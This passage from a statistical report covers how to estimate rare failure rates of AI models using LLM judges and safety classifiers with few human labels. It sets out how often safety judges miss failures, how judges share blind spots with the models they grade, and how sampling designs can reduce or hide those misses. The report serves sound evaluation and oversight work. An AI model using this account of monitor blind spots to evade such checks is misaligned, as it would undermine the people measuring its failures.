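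Using the notes as judge labels might raise recall a great deal, but nobody has checked how many notes were right. Two annotators independently read 80 of the generated conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common, so at least one annotator noticed a defect in 16 (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations it graded. If the two sets are comparable, most notes were false alarms or described things the annotators did not count as defects.

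Human annotators also miss failures. One annotator found only 8 of the other's 15 defective conversations, and 7 of their 8 disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. The 3/n bound covers only failures that the labellers would recognise.

Many of the defects could be detected only by reading several turns. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that relies mainly on the last reply can't determine whether the cart contains milk.

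Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect of such missing context by giving three judges the same texts with and without the source material. Balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of acceptable items that the judge passes) is 0.5 for a judge that guesses at random. It was 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more.

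In one example, a system answered that the retrieved passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price range. The answer was careful and fluent, and a judge given only the answer passed it all three times. The judge flagged the answer once it was given the passages too. A judge's measured recall therefore applies only when the judge is given the same material as in the test.

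### Miss rates of safety judges

In published tests, safety judges miss anywhere from almost no failures to most of them. The table includes the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, for comparison.

| Source | Judge | Failures people confirmed | Share the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | Language-model judge | 186 | 2% |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Language-model judge | About 195 | About 13% |
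| Wan and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 48 | 44% |
| Wan and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | 48 | 73% |

The third row comes from *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), where two safety experts checked the judge on 270 responses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision implies about 195 real violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The misses involved subtle harms.

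The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. That holds for its own data, where about 72% of the checked responses were violations. But the judge also flagged about 13% of the acceptable responses, so on a model that fails 1% of the time it would flag about 14% of responses. *SARSteer* describes its rates as upper bounds because its judge tends to overcount violations. Either description could be wrong at a different failure rate.

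Judges differ in whether they more often miss failures or raise false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, under every prompt tried. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 and 20 to 1 with two prompts that gave no examples, and by about 5 to 1 with examples. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading some responses, disproportionately the bad ones. If an evaluator drops ungraded outputs, those failures are missing from the judged set.

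By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that the safety judge WildGuard often mislabels refusals as compliance but rarely mislabels compliance as refusal. An evaluator who needs high recall would prefer this kind of judge, even though people would have more flags to check.

### Blind spots shared with the graded model

A judge is especially likely to miss a mistake it would also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. When the judge and the other model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the effect was strongest for models from the same provider.

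Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that errors are about as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share rose slightly.

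The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation c, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + c √( p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂) )

Two models will sometimes both be wrong even if their errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases if the errors are independent, and on 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the better model's errors. A judge with that record would have a recall of about 40%. Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to overlap more when one model grades text that another has written.

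Models share some errors because they interpret a problem the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer on four of 198 problems (2%), so checking for disagreement would not catch these errors. In one, all four made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this overlap. Adding judges is therefore a limited remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones.

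The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A judge's recall on an older model's failures could therefore overstate its recall on a newer one's. Recall measured on planted failures could also be too high if a person or a different model wrote them, because they leave out the mistakes the judge and the graded model share.

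*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error rates against true answers for each pair of judge and graded model. This is practical when a model gets a fifth of its answers wrong, but at a failure rate of θ = 0.1%, each pair would need tens of thousands of human labels.

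## Choosing which outputs people label

Random sampling uses most of the labels on outputs that are unlikely to be failures. With the example judge and a failure rate of θ = 1%, a random 1,000 outputs include about 974 that the judge did not flag, of which only four are failures, and 26 that it flagged, of which six are failures. The flagged outputs account for 54% of the variance that remains after power tuning, because nearly a quarter of them are failures and people have labelled so few of them. An evaluator can reduce that variance by labelling more flagged outputs and fewer unflagged ones.

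### Known sampling probabilities

Uneven sampling causes no bias if every output has a known, nonzero chance π of getting a human label and each labelled failure counts as 1/π failures. If people label one in 114 unflagged outputs, each failure they find in that group counts as 114. On average, every failure in the full set contributes π × 1/π = 1 to the total.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* violates the second condition because π was zero for every unflagged output, and no weighting can correct for that.

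With uneven sampling, the outputs that people did not label are no longer a random sample. Song and colleagues therefore favour averaging the judge's labels over all outputs, since averaging over the unlabelled ones alone requires extra weights and is less efficient.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose a share s of the n human labels goes to flagged outputs and the rest to unflagged ones, with random sampling inside each group. The estimate is Tenenbein's, which weights the failure rate found in each group by the group's share of all outputs. If the judged set is very large, its variance is:

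Var(θ̂) = θ(1−θ)/n × [ ar/s + (1−a)(1−r)/(1−s) ]

The factor in front is the variance from a random sample of human labels with no judge, so the bracket is the variance ratio. It contains the judge's recall r and false-alarm rate a, but not θ. For the example judge it gives:

| Share of labels spent on flagged outputs | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (a random sample at θ = 1%) | 1.15 |
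| 5% | 1.53 |
| 10% | 1.80 |
| 15% | 1.85 |
| 30% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.51 |

A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman sets the best share by giving each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. Flagged outputs are 2.58% of the total and their labels have a standard deviation of 0.42, so their product is 0.011. For unflagged outputs the product is 97.42% × 0.064, or 0.062. Flagged outputs should therefore get about 15% of the labels. With 1,000 labels, people would find about 38 failures instead of ten, and the standard error would be 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from human labels alone. Any share from 5% to 30% keeps the factor above 1.5, so the evaluator doesn't need to hit 15% exactly.

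At the best share, the variance ratio is:

(√(ar) + √((1−a)(1−r)))²

This saving also remains in the limit as failures become rare, whereas the saving from a random sample falls to zero. The next table compares the two designs, assuming each judge's error rates stay the same.

| Judge | Random sample, θ = 1% | Random sample, θ = 0.1% | Neyman allocation, any θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
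| Same false-alarm rate, recall 100% | 1.49 | 1.05 | 50 |
| Recall 60%, no false alarms | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 6.7 |
| *SARSteer* judge | 1.06 | 1.01 | 4.3 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 1.25 | 1.03 | 3.6 |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.36 | 1.05 | 1.9 |

Good allocation removes most of the harm from false alarms, because people can check flags with little effort when there are few of them. It reduces the harm from misses much less. Recall caps the factor just as it does for random samples, so 60% recall still limits it to 2.5. Halving the example judge's false alarms would raise its factor from 1.85 to 2.0, while halving its misses would raise it to 3.1.

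Neyman allocation reverses the earlier advice about which judge to use. At θ = 0.1%, the HarmBench classifier was narrowly the best of the real judges with random sampling, but it is the worst of the four with Neyman allocation because it misses almost half the failures. The *SARSteer* judge was almost useless for rare failures with random sampling because of its false alarms, but it misses so few failures that it now saves about three-quarters of the labels.

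The figure of 50 calls for more caution. If recall is 100%, the best plan is to label only flagged outputs, but then nobody would notice if recall were lower. Llama Guard 3's figure of 6.7 is based on only three observed misses.

A classifier's score can guide sampling more finely than a yes-or-no label. Waldetoft and colleagues used scores to guide sampling in their count of Swedish police reports, which cut the variance by a factor of about 35. A yes-or-no judge would need recall above 97% to achieve the same reduction.

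### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, extend the idea to any number of groups, or strata. Their procedure is:

1. Divide the outputs into groups before labelling, for example by bands of the judge's score.
2. Decide how many human labels each group gets, and draw them at random within the group.
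3. Compute a tuned prediction-powered estimate in each group, with a separate weight λ for each.
4. Average the group estimates, weighting each by the group's share of all outputs, and combine their variances using the squares of those shares.

If the groups are "flagged" and "unflagged", the judge's label is the same for every output in a group, so step 3 makes no correction and the method reduces to the two-group estimate above. The correction can still help when the judge gives scores or the groups are defined another way. Fisch and colleagues prove that when each group gets labels in proportion to its size, stratifying never gives a higher large-sample variance than the ordinary method with a fixed λ.

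The best allocation is again Neyman's, but it uses the standard deviation of Y − λJ, the part of the human label that the judge doesn't explain. Researchers don't know this standard deviation before collecting labels, so they estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. Poor confidence scores make the allocation inefficient but do not bias the final estimate.

The tests used ten score bands on three datasets: 2,727 machine-written summaries, answers from a question-answering system that must cite its evidence, and the galaxy images from the original 2023 paper. Ordinary power tuning made intervals about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower, respectively, than those from human labels alone. Stratifying raised these reductions to as much as 20%, 30% and 35%. Narrowing an interval by 30% with human labels alone would take about twice as many labels. Using confidence scores to allocate labels helped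 most on the galaxies and only slightly on the two language datasets. The intervals still rely on the normal approximation, and evaluators can't use the design if their labels have already been collected.

### Active statistical inference

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives every output its own labelling probability, π. The estimator uses the augmented inverse-propensity weighting introduced earlier, with a prediction f in place of the judge's label. The best π is proportional to the square root of f's expected squared error, E[(Y − f)²], for outputs of that kind.

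In the batch version, the evaluator computes an uncertainty score for each output and scales the scores so that the expected number of labels fits the budget. The evaluator then mixes the scaled scores with uniform sampling and uses the resulting probabilities to choose at random which outputs people label. In the sequential version, the evaluator also updates the predictor as new labels arrive.

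Zrnic and Candès estimated approval of Joe Biden's messaging from a survey taken after the 2020 US election. Their active sampling method needed over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling, so most of the reduction came from using predictions. For a regression of income on age in census data, choosing which people to label made a larger difference, with active sampling needing over 60% fewer labels than uniform sampling. When they trained the survey predictor on only ten people, active sampling without further training could do worse than uniform sampling.

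For yes-or-no labels, their default uncertainty score is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of a failure. This works well for estimating an approval rating but not the rate of a rare failure. Suppose the example judge reports the correct probabilities, 23.3% for flagged outputs and 0.41% for unflagged ones. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities sends 60% of the labels to flagged outputs, which is the point in the first table where the judge saves nothing. Because the default omits the square root, it samples flagged outputs 57 times as densely as unflagged ones, when about seven times would be best. An equal mix of the default and uniform sampling raises the factor to 1.64.

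In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture more carefully. They label an initial batch, use it to model where the predictor errs, and pick the mixture of active and uniform sampling with the lowest variance under a worst-case error in that model. By default they mix geometrically, multiplying powers of the two probabilities. An equal geometric mix samples in proportion to the square root of the active-sampling probability, so it is close to optimal for rare failures.

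They tested this on three text-labelling tasks, with sampling based on GPT-4o's stated confidence. The model was often overconfident, and standard active sampling often produced very wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. But its guarantee holds only in large samples and requires a good estimate of the errors. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same brittleness by learning the labelling rule from a restricted class of smooth rules.

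### A simpler method that is hard to beat

These methods are usually compared with uniform sampling, which makes them look better than they are. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared them with a simpler method that divides the outputs into ten score bands, labels outputs from each band in proportion to its size, and takes a weighted average of the human labels with no correction. They used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, and labelled about a quarter of each pool.

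The robust active method had a smaller error than its uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple method for only four. After stratification, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 5%.

Allocating labels unequally based on the judge's confidence had much larger effects, lowering the error by 49.5% for one system and raising it by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge rated the answers in its top band as almost certain to be good, so the rule cut that band's labels from 25 to five. But people accepted only 77% of the answers in that band. When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations.

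When a pilot round of human labels determined the final allocation and all the labels were pooled, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 75% to 91% of the time. A group whose pilot labels happen to vary little gets few further labels, too few to correct the pilot's low estimate of its variation.

They advise starting with the simple method. But for rare failures and a yes-or-no judge, that method is equivalent to Tenenbein's estimator on a random sample, and the gain is a factor of 1.02 at θ = 0.1%. Only unequal allocation offers a worthwhile gain in this case, so the evaluator has to accept its risks.

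### Measuring policy violations at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has used uneven sampling every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An existing safety classifier gives each post a risk score, and a language model labels the sampled posts. In this report's terms, the classifier is the judge and the language model takes the place of the human labelers.

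The chance of drawing a post is proportional to:

(number of views)^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

In production, both exponents are 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of being drawn above zero, and posts without a score get a typical score. The estimate is violating posts' share of the sample's total views, after dividing each post's views by its draw probability. If the classifier deteriorates, the intervals widen but the estimate stays unbiased. In a simulation of severe deterioration, the interval widened by 63% and the bias remained below 0.3% of the rate.

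In three policy areas, the sample contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone. Finding more violations does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. In the running example, using 60% of the labels on flagged outputs would find 14 times as many failures as a random sample without improving precision.

The simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows the same effect. When 0.5% of posts were violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 with 10,000 labels made the interval 46% narrower, a reduction that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than without using the score.

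Sampling weights don't fix the language model's errors. Dobi and colleagues write prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, because these distort the measured rate most when violations are rare. They also have people check a subsample drawn with the same probabilities. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's disagreement with people approaches the smallest change they want to detect. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the first condition is met at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 randomly chosen acceptable posts without a false alarm.

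The team also checks whether a few heavily weighted posts largely determine a day's estimate. When an alert fires, experts review the violations with the most influence. This review is sensible, but it catches only false alarms, not misses. If experts examine rises in the rate more closely than falls, the reported rate could drift too low.

### Heavy weights on rarely sampled failures

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most samples. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and an evaluator uses 600 of 1,000 labels on flagged outputs, as the default active rule would with the example judge. People find about 17 failures among the flagged outputs, but in 85% of samples they find none among the 400 unflagged outputs. In those samples, the estimate is about 0.06%, and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 0.09%, which excludes the true rate.

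In the other 15% of samples, people find a missed failure. A single missed failure usually adds 0.24 percentage points, which raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The average estimate over all samples is the correct 0.1%, but an evaluator sees only one sample, and its estimate will probably be too low.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for safety tests of systems such as self-driving cars. In its example, a normally distributed quantity X causes a failure if it is very high or very low, but the tester samples only around the high values. For illustration, suppose X is standard normal and failures occur above 3 or below −2.7, so the true failure rate is 0.48%. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 3, the chance of a draw below −2.7 is about six in a billion.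 The weighted estimate settles at 0.135%, less than a third of the true rate, yet its measured error is small. Taking more draws, within any practical number, shrinks that measured error further without correcting the estimate.

A minimum sampling rate limits how large the weights and the variance can get. If half the labelling probability comes from uniform sampling, no weight can exceed twice its value under uniform sampling, and the variance can be at most about twice as high. Even so, the interval can be too narrow if the sample contains no failures that the grader missed.

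Exact bounds for each group avoid this, but they favour labelling more unflagged outputs. If 400 unflagged outputs are labelled and none are failures, missed failures could still make up as much as 0.73% of all outputs. With the 850 unflagged labels of the Neyman design, the figure is 0.34%. A random sample of 1,000 with no failures gives a bound of 0.30% on the whole failure rate. The assumption-free floor of 3/n still applies, and labelling flagged outputs does not lower the bound on missed failures.

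### Planning the number of labels

Before collecting anything, an evaluator can work out how many labels a test will need. Chen, Guo and Li derive the formula for tuned prediction-powered inference with random sampling. To detect a difference Δ between the true rate and a limit, using a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, a study with a very large judged set needs about:

n = θ(1−θ)(1−ρ²) × (2.80/Δ)²

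The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The evaluator can compute ρ² from an assumed failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate. There is also an exact version for a smaller judged set. With 100,000 judge labels, the exact version adds only about ten human labels to the example judge's requirement at θ = 1%.

For Neyman allocation, the variance ratio from earlier in this section replaces 1 − ρ². The table lists how many labels are needed to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit 50% higher than its true rate.

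| True rate and limit | No judge | Example judge, random sample | Example judge, Neyman | Llama Guard 3's error rates, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, limit 1.5% | 3,110 | 2,700 | 1,680 | 460 |
| 0.1%, limit 0.15% | 31,400 | 30,800 | 17,000 | 4,650 |

When two models are evaluated on separate samples, the variance of the estimated difference between them is the sum of the variances of the two estimates. If both models answer the same prompts, the relevant correlation is across prompts, between the difference in the models' human labels and the difference in their judge labels. That correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation between human and judge labels for either model alone.

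The low label counts in the last column rely on the normal approximation in a setting where it fails. In the first row, about 300 of the 460 labels go to unflagged outputs, and the chance that those 300 include any missed failure is less than one in five. If people find none, missed failures could still make up 1% of outputs. Flagged failures account for another 0.94%, so the evaluator could not rule out a total above 1.5%. To rule that out without assuming the judge's recall, people would need to read at least 530 unflagged outputs and find no failures, and also read enough flagged outputs to estimate the 0.94% precisely.

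## Using judge scores, several judges and prior knowledge

A yes-or-no flag doesn't show how sure the judge was. An evaluator can ask the judge for a score instead, run more than one judge, or use what is already known about the judge's accuracy. Each can reduce the number of human labels needed, but none can make up for evidence that the judge never sees.

### What a score adds

Suppose the example judge also gives each output a score, and the scores divide 10,000 outputs as follows.

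| Judge's score | Outputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Flagged, low | 198 | 20 | 10% |
| Unflagged, high | 942 | 25 | 2.7% |
| Unflagged, low | 8,800 | 15 | 0.2% |

The flag alone removes 13% of the variance of the human labels. Replacing each score with the failure rate in its band removes 29% and raises the sample efficiency factor from 1.15 to 1.40.

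Nearly all of this gain comes from splitting the flagged outputs, since splitting the unflagged ones adds only half a percentage point. A stricter yes-or-no judge that flagged only the top band would remove 26%, so an evaluator who can only move the threshold still gets most of the benefit.

### The ceiling

Write X for everything the judge can see. Iyanda and Arief prove that for any score computed from X:

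ρ² = (squared correlation between the score and P(Y=1|X)) × Var(P(Y=1|X)) / (θ(1−θ))

The first factor measures how well the judge uses its information and is at most 1, so the second factor is an upper bound on ρ² for any judge that sees only X. The bound exists because no function of X can predict the uncertainty in Y that remains once X is known.

The ceiling also equals (q − θ)/(1 − θ), where q is the average of P(Y=1|X) over the real failures. This is the probability of failure that an ideal reader of X would give to real failures, on average. When failures are rare, the ceiling is close to q, so saving nine in ten human labels requires a q of about 90%.

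Suppose a model states in 5% of its outputs that it searched the web, and one in five of these statements is false, so θ is 1%. A judge that reads only the conversation can find the statements but can't tell which are false, so at best it assigns each a 20% probability of failure. Then q is 20%, the ceiling is 0.19, and the factor is at most 1.24. A judge that also sees the log of the model's searches can tell which statements are false, so its ceiling is 1.

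In Iyanda and Arief's power-grid simulation, halving the noise that the inputs did not capture raised the ceiling from 0.64 to 0.79. Their best classifier was within about 5% of the ceiling, so a better classifier with the same inputs could have gained little. They advise grid operators to invest in inputs before models.

### Probability scores on MMLU

Dorner and colleagues compared scores with yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. They took the probabilities the judge gave to the four answer letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and scored each graded model's answer by its rescaled probability.

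Using these scores saved more labels than using the verdicts, but it raised the savings above a factor of two for only one more model, Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The savings stayed below a factor of two for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were only slightly less accurate than the judge, and for the more accurate Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Dorner and colleagues also extend their factor-of-two limit to scores, but only for power tuning, not for every unbiased estimator. Let R be the probability of failure given the judge's score, and suppose someone guesses "failure" for each output with probability R and "success" otherwise. If these guesses are right no more often than the model succeeds, the factor can't exceed two.

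The argument is much the same as for yes-or-no judges. A guess is wrong with probability 2R(1−R), which on average is twice the variance that the score leaves, so at least θ/2 of the variance remains. In this form, the condition nearly restates the conclusion, so it does little to help an evaluator predict how much a score will save. The original condition for yes-or-no judges is easier to use because it needs only an agreement rate.

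### Recalibrating scores

A score can rank outputs well and still have the wrong scale. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the scale in three steps:

1. Use the labelled set to fit a curve that converts scores into failure rates.
2. Apply the curve to every output, whether or not a person labelled it.
3. Average the results.

The estimate needs no separate rectifier, because the fitted values already average to the human failure rate on the labelled set. If the curve is a straight line, the method matches power tuning in large samples, provided λ can take any value. Isotonic regression instead fits the best curve that never falls as the score rises. In large samples, the resulting estimate has a variance no higher than with any other non-decreasing conversion of the score.

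They tested this on two public collections of language-model answers. They used one to estimate how often people prefer a model's answers, and the other to estimate how often the first answer in a pair is the correct one. With 100 human labels, the plain method applied to raw scores did much worse than using the human labels alone. On the preference data, its mean squared error was about 350 times as large, mostly because some judges' scores were on a very different scale from the labels.

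Linear recalibration removed this loss but improved only slightly on human labels alone. It reduced the squared error by 2.4% on preferences and 9.8% on correctness, equivalent to about 2% and 11% more labels. With 400 labels, the reductions were 2.6% and 10.5%. Neither collection measures a rare failure.

The judge ArmoRM ranked outcomes on mathematics questions well, but its raw scores were poorly scaled. The share of correct outcomes rose from 8% in its lowest score band to 92% in its highest. Used as predictions, however, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.47, compared with 0.25 for always guessing one half. Recalibrating them on 100 labels lowered the error to 0.20.

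Flexible curves need more labels. In simulations with 20 labels, nominal 95% intervals from isotonic regression contained the truth only 81–87% of the time. Leaving each output out of the fit used to predict it raised coverage to 90.5–92.5%, but widened the intervals and increased the errors. When failures are rare, even 1,000 labels may be too few, because at θ = 1% the whole curve depends on the judge scores of about ten failures.

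*Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the judge's whole predictive distribution instead of a single number. In one test, GPT-5.4 nano read wine reviews and gave a probability to each of 20 possible ratings, to help estimate how ratings depend on price. Using all 20 probabilities gave shorter intervals than using only the average or most likely rating. The method also shortened intervals for a model of forest types and for a study of politeness.

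For a yes-or-no label, a predictive distribution is a single probability, so the method adds nothing to a recalibrated probability score. It could still help if the judge grades severity from 1 to 10, because the probability of a 9 or 10 may predict a failure better than the average grade.

### Flagging an output if any judge flags it

The simplest way to combine judges is to count an output as flagged if any of them flags it. This raises recall but also the false-alarm rate. Requiring every judge to flag the output lowers both.

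The table shows results for combining two judges, each with the example judge's error rates, on a model with θ = 1%. "Correlated" means the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both among failures and among acceptable outputs.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Factor, random sample | Factor, Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 2.0% | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 84% | 4.0% | 1.16 | 3.0 |
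| Both flag, independent errors | 36% | 0.04% | 1.47 | 1.5 |
| Either flags, correlated errors | 72% | 3.0% | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Both flag, correlated errors | 48% | 1.0% | 1.17 | 1.6 |

If people label a random sample, the "either" rule gains almost nothing, because the extra false alarms cancel out the extra recall. The rule does worse with more judges. Nine independent judges of this kind would together catch nearly every failure, but they would also flag a sixth of acceptable outputs, and the factor would fall to 1.05. If people label flagged outputs more densely, the "either" rule is the better choice, because false alarms then matter much less than misses.

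When judges' errors are correlated, shared false alarms raise the "both" rule's false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 1%, which removes most of the gain on a random sample. Shared misses limit recall under the "either" rule, because adding judges doesn't help detect a failure that all of them miss.

For the coffee-ordering agent, counting a conversation as defective if either of the two annotators marked it raised the total only from 15 to 16. For models, Gorbett and colleagues' probes suggest a somewhat larger benefit. If a second judge caught 40% of the first one's misses, as in their data, recall would rise from 60% to 76%. It would rise to 84% if the judges were independent.

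### Regression on several judges

Power tuning extends to several judges by giving each its own weight:

θ̂ = (average human label) + sum over judges of λₖ × (average Jₖ on the judged set − average Jₖ on the labelled set)

For a very large judged set, the best weights are the coefficients from a regression of the human labels on all the judges' labels. The regression's R² is the share of variance removed. With the two judges above, this gives a factor of 1.31 if their errors are independent and 1.20 if they are correlated.

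A weighted sum of the judges' flags badly understates how strongly two flags together indicate a failure, because it only adds their separate contributions. With independent errors, 90% of outputs that both judges flag are failures, compared with 11% of those that only one flags. Estimating a separate failure rate for zero, one and two flags raises the factor to 1.59, or 1.21 with correlated errors. But every extra rate or weight has to be estimated from the same few labelled failures.

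Judges also differ in price. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which judges to run on which outputs within a fixed budget. One possible plan is a cascade: people label a few outputs, an expensive judge grades more, and a cheap judge grades a very large number. The cheap judge's labels improve the estimate of the expensive judge's average, which improves the estimate of the human average.

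Their method finds the best plan from the costs and the covariances between all the labels. In three sets of experiments on language-model evaluation, it had lower error than existing methods for the same budget. It relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as the budget grew. If the covariances are unknown, they have to be estimated from a pilot sample or an earlier dataset, and a small pilot sample may contain no failures.

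### How much 32 judges add

If every pair of k judges has an error correlation of c, their average is worth about

k / (1 + (k−1)c)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/c, so a correlation of 0.5 means that no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* derives a ceiling of this type for panels whose errors remain positively correlated.

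*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three language-inference tasks for which many people had labelled every item. The models together were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes, based on which items they got right and wrong. Two effective votes from 32 judges imply an average error correlation of nearly one half under the formula above.

They also measured how closely the panel's mix of answers matched the mix of human answers. By that standard, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

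Choosing different judges worked better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, swapping models from the top six for models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of their diversity by 25–56%. An evaluator who already has a strong judge may therefore gain more from a weaker judge that makes different mistakes than from another strong one.

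A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single judge, as it was for the panel of nine in Kohli's study. Regression can avoid this problem by giving redundant judges little or no weight, if there are enough labels to estimate the weights.

### Bayesian prediction-powered inference

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) puts a prior distribution on each unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no judge, these are the flag rate and the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs. The method draws thousands of values for each quantity from its posterior distribution, combines each set of draws into an overall failure rate, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those rates. This "chain rule" estimate has the same structure as Tenenbein's.

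Hofer and colleagues deliberately use weak priors. For a proportion, they use the Jeffreys prior, which acts like adding half a failure and half a success to the data. They find that their Bayesian version of the plain method gives almost the same intervals as the standard version. The chain-rule version improves substantially on the plain method when a judge gives discrete, uncalibrated labels, as prompted language models often do.

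The half failure that the Jeffreys prior adds to the count matters little when people find hundreds of failures, but it largely determines the upper bound when they find none. If people label 1,000 outputs and find no failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.19% from the human labels alone, well below the exact binomial bound of 0.30%. But if the true rate is 0.2%, people will find no failures in about 14% of such samples, and the Jeffreys bound will then be too low. The Bayesian interval correctly describes the beliefs of someone who holds the prior, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage at every true failure rate.

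Adding the example judge cancels the apparent gain. In the earlier sample with 20 false alarms and no failures, the flagged and unflagged groups each get their own half-failure. This raises the upper bound to about 0.30% and doubles the average estimate from 0.05% to 0.10%.

### A prior on the judge's bias

*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) puts the prior on the rectifier instead. Its horseshoe prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which represents a judge that is usually close to unbiased but occasionally far off. The method finds the interval with the shortest expected length under this prior, while keeping the stated coverage whatever the true bias is.

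The coverage guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, but it relies on a normal approximation and applies only in large samples. With the horseshoe prior, the interval reverts to the ordinary prediction-powered interval when the estimated bias is many standard errors from zero. With a normal prior, a badly biased judge can make the interval arbitrarily wide.

On the protein, galaxy and deforestation data used to test earlier methods, the horseshoe version gave shorter intervals and smaller errors than power tuning, with similar coverage. In a regression on census data, however, it did worse than the alternatives for one coefficient when there were few labels, but caught up as the number of labels grew.

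The judges that suit this prior differ from those that suit power tuning. OpenAI Moderation's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled in Wan and colleagues' data, so it would fit the prior fairly well, but power tuning gains almost nothing from its labels. The example judge fits the prior badly because its flag rate is far too high.

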